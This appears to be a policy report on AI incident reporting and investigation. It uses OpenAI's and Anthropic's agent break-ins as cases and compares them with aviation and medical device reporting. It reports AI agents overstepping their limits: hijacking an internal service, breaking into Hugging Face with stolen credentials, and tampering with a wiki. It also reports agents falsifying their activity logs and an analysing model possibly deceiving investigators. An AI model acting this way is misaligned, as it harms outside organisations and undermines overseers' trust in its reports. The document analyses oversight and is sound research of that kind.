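Snow's conclusion follows easily for three of the law's four categories. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for loss of control and for access to model weights. The damage was far less than $1 billion, which rules out a catastrophe.

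The fourth category, a model that deceives its developer, is harder to dismiss. Mission Local cites an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion doesn't apply, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. California could therefore have asked whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The office may have considered this question and decided that the deception showed no such risk, but the remarks quoted from the hearing don't include its reasoning.

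If the break-in had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a shorter one would have gained the authorities almost nothing.

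A duty to report the earlier events might have helped more. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. Under the FRONTIER bill, that might have counted as a reportable loss of control. A 72-hour reporting period starting on 5 July would have ended on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could then have asked why OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July. The report still might not have prevented the breach, because three days is very little time for an agency to read a report and act on it.

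California legislators were unhappy with the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the incident shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

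### Which European deadline applied to the wiki

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing the central question under Article 55.

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so the Code's numerical deadlines apply to it, but the wiki episode fits none of the Code's categories well. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused serious harm. The closest category is a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Even if Olejnik is right, an attempt to tamper with a dormant wiki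 may not count as serious.

If OpenAI became aware of the episode on 31 July, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August and a 15-day deadline on 15 August. If none of the Code's categories applied, OpenAI's report may have been voluntary, with no deadline. The Commission could show other developers how it interprets the Code by publishing the filing date and category, which would reveal nothing confidential about the model.

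### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

OpenAI said on 28 July that the main model behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release (OpenAI (2026)). This matters legally because the AI Act mostly regulates products on the market.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by Küsters for the think tank CEP, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters sees the gap as structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

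Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view of this incident. At least three arguments support a duty to report.

The exemption does not cover real-world testing (MLex, 2026), and these agents attacked real companies. But MLex reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

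The argument that the Act applies is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer can't easily rely on it for a model that customers already use. OpenAI described only the research prototype as "pre-release". GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the damage, but the Act does not limit reports to the model mainly responsible.

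The Code of Practice could also require reporting. act legal explains that a signatory's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can hardly extend the Act to a model that the Act exempts.

The Hugging Face breach was probably reportable, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the research prototype had acted alone, Küsters would have the stronger case. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki came from released models. OpenAI reported both incidents to the Commission, but a cautious company may file a report without conceding that it had to.

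Küsters asks the Commission to explain, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents from pre-release testing. Guidance could clarify what happens when a test affects outsiders. Legislators would probably have to amend Article 2(8) to cover a test that stays inside the developer's own systems, however dangerous it is.

### Investigations in Europe and the United States

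In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information to get more detail on the breaches and find out whether they had affected EU-based organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first enforcement test of the Act's rules.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, they could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission could examine how the companies ran their tests as well as what they reported, but the same objection about unreleased models applies. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests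 for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Hugging Face breach also happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The companies may argue that the Commission cannot apply those powers, which include fines, to conduct from July.

In the United States, officials have relied on general powers because the AI laws did not apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A preservation demand is a sensible early step because a developer might otherwise delete logs routinely.

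The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can compel answers, but it has to connect them to unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can sometimes hide a safety incident without misleading customers.

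Members of Congress have had less success getting answers from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. When the wiki story broke, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who works on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent the company questions to answer by 24 September, and used the letter to argue for his bill on mandatory independent audits. A company faces no penalty for ignoring a legislator's letter, unlike a subpoena.

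Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face breach, would not have required a report of it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, as the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to shut down their most powerful models. Developers would also have to report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if these occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors could delete this exception, which may be there because the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had publicly disclosed the breach.

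### OpenAI's explanation and its voluntary framework

OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence about each episode. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with an established procedure for telling victims and the public. It treated the wiki as a case of misalignment (behaviour that departs from the developer's intent), which The Next Web interprets as treating it like a research finding. Researchers usually publish findings when they have finished studying them, so nobody was working to a deadline.

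In a statement that Satter reported for Reuters on 5 September, the company said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. The claim is partly right, because the wiki episode fits the Code of Practice poorly. But the agents had affected someone else's website, and a developer doesn't need an industry standard to contact the owner.

OpenAI already had a written procedure for more serious events. The section on critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers detection, investigation and external reporting. That same month, one of the company's teams noticed the agents' activity, but the warning did not reach the people who later needed it. Since the summer, OpenAI has tightened its rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless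 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what it will disclose, the process it will follow and what each report will contain. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

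The framework can apply to behaviour that no reporting law covers, including episodes without measurable harm, which makes it a useful source of information about near misses for other developers. However, OpenAI decides which episodes qualify and can change its timetable at any time. No AI regulator can fine it for missing its own deadlines, though the FTC might investigate if the company broke a public promise to its customers.

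Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that legislators should expand the existing laws. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, arguing that AI systems able to speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026)).

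### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity rules throughout development. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on 3 August for compulsory disclosure of such attacks.

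The proposed wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents used stolen credentials to reach private data. It would probably not cover the wiki, because anyone could edit the site and it held nothing confidential. A developer could also satisfy a duty to monitor without telling anyone what it found, so the legislature would need to add these events to the definition of a critical safety incident. Dropping the injury requirement for loss of control, as FRONTIER does, would be simpler and would not depend on whether the victim held confidential data.

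Some observers distrust OpenAI's motives. The company lobbied against SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. His objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than against reporting, because a small company can file a brief notice at little cost.

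California does not appear to have amended the law. The request arrived in the last days of a legislative session due to end on 31 August, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether any change could pass in time. When Mission Local asked about the gap in September, Newsom's office defended SB 53, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York would not require a report of an identical break-in, and neither would California unless its legislature amends the law in 2027.

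## Investigating the incident

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its Claude models and called them closer to operational failures. A misconfigured test environment had left the models online, and they seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were too willing to do harm to finish a task. The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

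A remedy based on the July notice would have fixed the network settings and left the models unchanged. The notice's incident count was also wrong. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a batch that their first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. They still have not found a single root cause.

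*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of such incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions planted in a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). The Claude attacks probably involved more than one kind of factor. An investigator needs access to the system and its documentation, as well as the logs, to tell them apart.

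The developer has all of this, but it may be investigating its own negligence. An outside body invited by the developer has less of a conflict of interest but works on the developer's terms. A regulator may be able to compel answers, but it may also have approved the product. An independent investigator with legal powers avoids these conflicts, but a government has to create and fund one. Aviation has decades of experience with all these arrangements.

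### Who reports and who investigates in aviation

Under a US regulation, 14 CFR 21.3, an aircraft manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours about certain failures, including engine failures and faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The duty also covers a defect that could cause one of these events, even if nobody has been hurt. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer determines that the failure or defect exists. If an accident investigation shows that a design or manufacturing defect makes the product unsafe, the FAA can require the manufacturer to report what its own investigation found and how it proposes to correct the defect.

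Aircraft accidents follow a separate procedure under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each can send a representative. For all but the lightest aircraft, the lead country sends a preliminary report within 30 days, which sets out facts and usually gives no cause. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. Annex 13 also covers near misses in which an accident was highly likely.

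EU Regulation 376/2014 deals mostly with lesser aviation events. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and other staff must report a listed event within 72 hours, and their employer must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. If the employer identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the employee's report and final results, in principle, within three months.

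The aviation deadlines run from the date of the report, so a slow repair does not delay the explanation, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice it can. The aviation timetable would suit AI better than the Code's, provided developers could ask for an extension when the cause was hard to trace in a model's training.

### Why the US investigator is separate from the regulator

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the FAA regulates aviation. The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in a 1974 law, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise transport regulators and cannot do this properly while tied to them. If the FAA investigated the crash of an aircraft it had certified, it would partly be judging its own work.

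The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. It also relies on the manufacturer's engineers, since few other people understand the aircraft as well. Companies involved in an accident can contribute technical staff to the fact-finding, but not lawyers or insurers. The board's own staff write the analysis. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, which makes it less risky for a company to be candid.

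The NTSB cannot order a repair, however. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA relied on a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. Two years later the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

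### Confidential reports and "just culture"

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. That accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme that NASA runs.

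A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to ASRS can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The waiver has conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

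NASA returns a dated receipt, which the pilot can later use as proof of filing. The FAA can still record the violation, but the pilot avoids the penalty.

The waiver is an early example of what safety specialists now call "just culture". Regulation 376/2014 defines this as a culture that does not punish staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. One common test is whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person leaves in place the conditions that led to the error, and the next employee could repeat it.

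Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees an alert, mistakes it for one of the day's 40 false alarms and lets a test continue. A competent colleague might easily have made the same mistake, so it is more useful to investigate the alarm system than the engineer. An engineer who recognises a break-in and deletes the logs to protect a launch date is to blame. Cases are harder to judge when someone knew of a risk and accepted it under pressure. The investigator then has to find out how obvious the risk was and who applied the pressure.

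A confidential scheme for AI staff would need a different incentive from the one in ASRS. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so the law would have to protect them from both. Removing names would protect them less than it protects pilots, because there are so few laboratories. The host would therefore have to combine reports from several companies or delay publication until the details were less revealing.

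### What aviation's schemes have achieved

Protecting staff from punishment can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made confidential reporting compulsory for aviation staff and shielded them from most penalties. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, manufacturers and government bodies. The number rose because controllers had previously kept most of these events to themselves.

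Incident reporting can become nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. But a bird strike usually leaves visible damage and nobody gets blamed for it, so reporting of concealed or embarrassing failures is likely to be much less complete.

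It is harder to show that the reports saved lives. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of US officials and industry, used accident findings and airline data to choose safety improvements. It credits this work with an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. But airlines were also installing better terrain and collision warnings in those years, and nobody has separated the effect of reporting from that of the equipment.

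Authorities can also collect reports without learning much from them. In 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no way, at national level, to fully compile and analyse the reports that airline employees filed under another voluntary programme. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary too, so a rise in reports of one problem may only mean that more pilots have heard about it.

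### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

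| Date | What Boeing knew | When the FAA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not share the result during certification, according to the House transportation committee |
| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX realised that MCAS now also operated at low speeds | The FAA group that set pilot training learned this after the Lion Air crash |
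| August 2017 | The sensor alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, leaving it dead on more than 80% of the fleet | November 2018, after the Lion Air crash |

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, so the 2012 test was direct evidence against the design. The House committee's September 2020 report found that some of the Boeing employees who knew the result were also authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had delegated part of its checking to these employees, who did not tell the agency about the result.

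Boeing planned to fix the alert in a software update due in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without a working one. In May 2019 it said its own review had found no adverse effect on safety. The 24-hour reporting duty in 14 CFR 21.3 was of little use because the rule's list of reportable failures does not mention cockpit alerts, and the manufacturer decides whether a defect could lead to a listed failure.

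Indonesia's investigators thought the missing alert did affect safety. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned by 21 degrees. Because no alert appeared, the crew on the previous flight could not report one in the maintenance log, and mechanics lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor. That crew faced the same fault the night before the crash and saved the aircraft by switching off the automatic trim. Their log entry mentioned neither switching off the trim nor the continuous stall warning, so the next crew took off without knowing about the near miss.

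Other inquiries found faults at both Boeing and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's submissions had not presented MCAS as a complete system and that the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS. The NTSB found that Boeing had not properly tested how pilots would react when a single fault set off several alarms at once. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

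Early reporting did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. Indonesia published its preliminary report on time, in November 2018, with flight data showing the repeated nose-down commands. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the Ethiopian crash. By then the FAA already had the essential facts about MCAS, and had judged that a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing rewrote the software.

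Independent investigators can also disagree. Ethiopia's final report took almost four years and blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor data. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and published its objections separately. Readers could compare the two explanations because neither Boeing nor Ethiopia could stop the NTSB from publishing.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

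OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach with its own staff and outsiders it chose. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigation's terms unusually fully. The researchers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether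 the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans.

METR had proposed a much fuller inquiry shortly before. The table compares that proposal, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the researchers obtained.

| What METR proposed | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
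|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
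| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

A sample that the developer selects can mislead investigators even when the developer is trying to help. Wijk and colleagues had expected to visit for only two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a third visit they received 1,196, chosen by the simpler rule of including every agent found to have used the main message board. They substantially revised their report after each return visit.

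Some evidence was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the internal service that agents had been using to leave each other messages. This was a reasonable way to contain the earlier security problem, but it erased the stored messages, which a copy made first would have preserved. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the log of their own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsification.

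The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. A future inquiry could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat the main analyses.

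OpenAI paid the researchers no fee, but it gave them about $400,000 in computing credits and could redact any non-public information. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report marks as redacted. One marked redaction concerns how the research prototype was trained and used, where an investigator would look for the origin of the behaviour. Critics add that a company with this much control can decline to invite back an investigator who causes it trouble.

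The inquiry gave the public a detailed account of the agents' conduct that it would not otherwise have. It was much less useful for judging OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". In the Boeing case, the most damaging findings concerned who had known what, and whom they had told. The agreement with OpenAI excluded most questions of that kind.

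Anthropic has offered broader terms in its agreement with METR, which covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the company intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has also begun to receive employee-like access for its wider risk assessments.

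An investigator with access to evidence may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed risk rather than an incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot see the evidence.

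### A public investigator for AI

Critics of the FRONTIER bill say it would not fill this gap. They read it as creating an office to receive incident reports without giving it power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. Even if the Under Secretary required an account of the cause, the developer would write it. A lawsuit by a state attorney general could force a company to hand over documents, but it would focus on finding a violation, and a serious incident may have a cause that broke no rule.

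The United States has already tried an investigation board for cybersecurity. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members came from government and from security and technology companies.

The board's best-known review concerned hackers linked to China who stole a Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it thought was the likely explanation for the theft. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, when the board's repeated questions led it to do so.

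The board had no subpoena power, so it needed Microsoft's cooperation. It also had no statutory protection. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. That dissolved the board partway through its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies.

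Even the proposed law would have kept the board inside the Department of Homeland Security. The department also contains CISA, which helps defend against such attacks, so the board could have had to judge a sister agency. Congress had removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict.

In another proposal, members of both parties in Congress wanted a single board to cover cybersecurity and AI after a series of technology outages, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. A joint board makes sense for cases such as the Hugging Face breach, which was both a cyberattack and a failure of model behaviour. It would need AI researchers as well as security specialists, and enough money to buy its own computing power. At the rate of the OpenAI inquiry, analysis alone could cost about $67,000 a day.

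Subpoena power matters most, because it would let the board decide which dates and questions to examine. The board should also control its own reports, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker or reveal a genuine trade secret. Like FRONTIER, the bill has little time left before the current Congress ends.

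## Finding late and missing reports

An authority can work out how late a report is from the dates in it, but if a developer never reports an incident, the authority has to hear about it from somebody else. The AI laws are too new for anyone to know how often developers report late or not at all. But medical device makers have had to report to the US government since December 1984, and auditors, journalists and researchers have checked their compliance many times.

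### Deadlines for medical device makers

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 calendar days of receiving information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. The regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the FDA treats a manufacturer as knowing any fact it could learn by testing the device or contacting the hospital.

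Under eCFR's *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, a manufacturer has five working days to report after learning that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA can also request a five-day report in writing, and the manufacturer must then report later events of the same kind within five working days for as long as the request specifies. An AI authority could use a similar power after discovering that a developer had missed a report.

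The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets shorter limits, which run from the manufacturer's awareness.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Death, or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 30 days | 15 days |

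A European manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the same period. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes a plan to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for less critical incidents.

### How many reports arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of lateness in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. They examined every initial report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's public database, between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the FDA received the report. The sample contained 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of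 patient safety concerns* gives the results.

| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were clearly late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million also includes reports with unusable dates. If all of those were late too, the share would be 29%. The true share is between 13.5% and 29%, assuming that manufacturers gave honest dates in the other reports.

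Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. Manufacturers were clearly late with 7% of death reports, compared with 14% of malfunction reports.

Three companies sent more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Large companies file more reports overall, so the company with the largest share wasn't necessarily late most often. But a regulator could probably prevent much of the late reporting by dealing with a few firms.

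Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. The maker of one glucose monitor had steadily filed reports on time, then sent all its late ones in the month it recalled the device. Those made up 7% of all the late reports in the study. Before the recall, the company would have seemed compliant to an official watching the database.

Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers were late. Some may have withheld bad news, while others may have been verifying what had happened. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about foam in its breathing devices before it told the FDA. The regulation does not excuse a delay for verification, because a manufacturer can file what it knows and send a supplement later.

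The study counted any report within 30 days as on time, so it did not test the five-day deadline. An older audit of that deadline found that manufacturers filed only 54 five-day reports in 2007 and that 31% of them were late, down from 64% in 2003, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009).

Neither California nor New York requires developers to report when they discovered an incident, so nobody could repeat the Everhart study with those states' reports. Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA make the notification date compulsory in electronic reports. AI authorities could do the same for the discovery date at almost no cost, by using a form that developers can't submit with that field blank. Investigators could then check the reported date against a dated customer complaint or security alert.

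### Reports the public could not see

For about two decades, the FDA itself kept millions of reports out of public view. Its "alternative summary reporting" programme let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of certain injuries and malfunctions to an internal database, though they still had to report deaths publicly. The FDA said the programme let it review known risks more efficiently. By the time it ended the programme in June 2019, it had granted 108 exemptions and received more than six million reports under them, according to MedTech Dive.

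The programme was so obscure that even a recent head of the FDA had not known of it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of harm linked to surgical staplers, while the internal one received almost 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. Makers of breast implants had used summary reports for more than 350,000 injuries, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

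The manufacturers had the FDA's permission, so these reports were not legally missing, but the arrangement made outside checking harder. Matt Baretich, an engineer who advises hospitals on device safety, told KFF Health News that he might have searched the public data, found nothing and wrongly concluded that a device had no problem. The FDA's own advisers could also be misled. A panel on pelvic mesh was shown figures of 476 adverse events in 2017, but was not told about almost 12,000 reports that manufacturers had filed that year under a separate exemption for devices in litigation. The FDA said those reports contained too little detail to be useful.

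The narrower replacement programme still lets manufacturers report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but not deaths or serious injuries, and the summaries appear in the public database.

California's confidentiality rules create a similar difficulty for people outside government. A researcher who discovers an AI incident cannot look up whether the developer has reported it. The authority could solve most of this problem by telling anyone who asks about an already public incident whether it has received a report. The European Commission did this for the German wiki without revealing any trade secrets.

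### What auditors found about missing reports

In the mid-1980s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tried to trace medical device problems from hospitals to the FDA. It asked hospital staff about problems with ten types of device, then contacted the organisations they had told, and any that those organisations had told in turn. Chelimsky (1987) described the results to Congress in *Medical Devices*. GAO identified 1,175 problems in its sample. Hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside the hospital, manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%.

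GAO asked about 1984, before manufacturers had a general duty to report, and chose devices that experts considered troublesome. The percentages therefore don't describe today's system, but the reasons reports were lost are still useful. More than half of the reports that hospitals sent to manufacturers went only to a regional office, much as warnings at OpenAI stayed with the team that first saw them. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and they did not report the one death in the sample. More than half the staff did not know they could report to the FDA.

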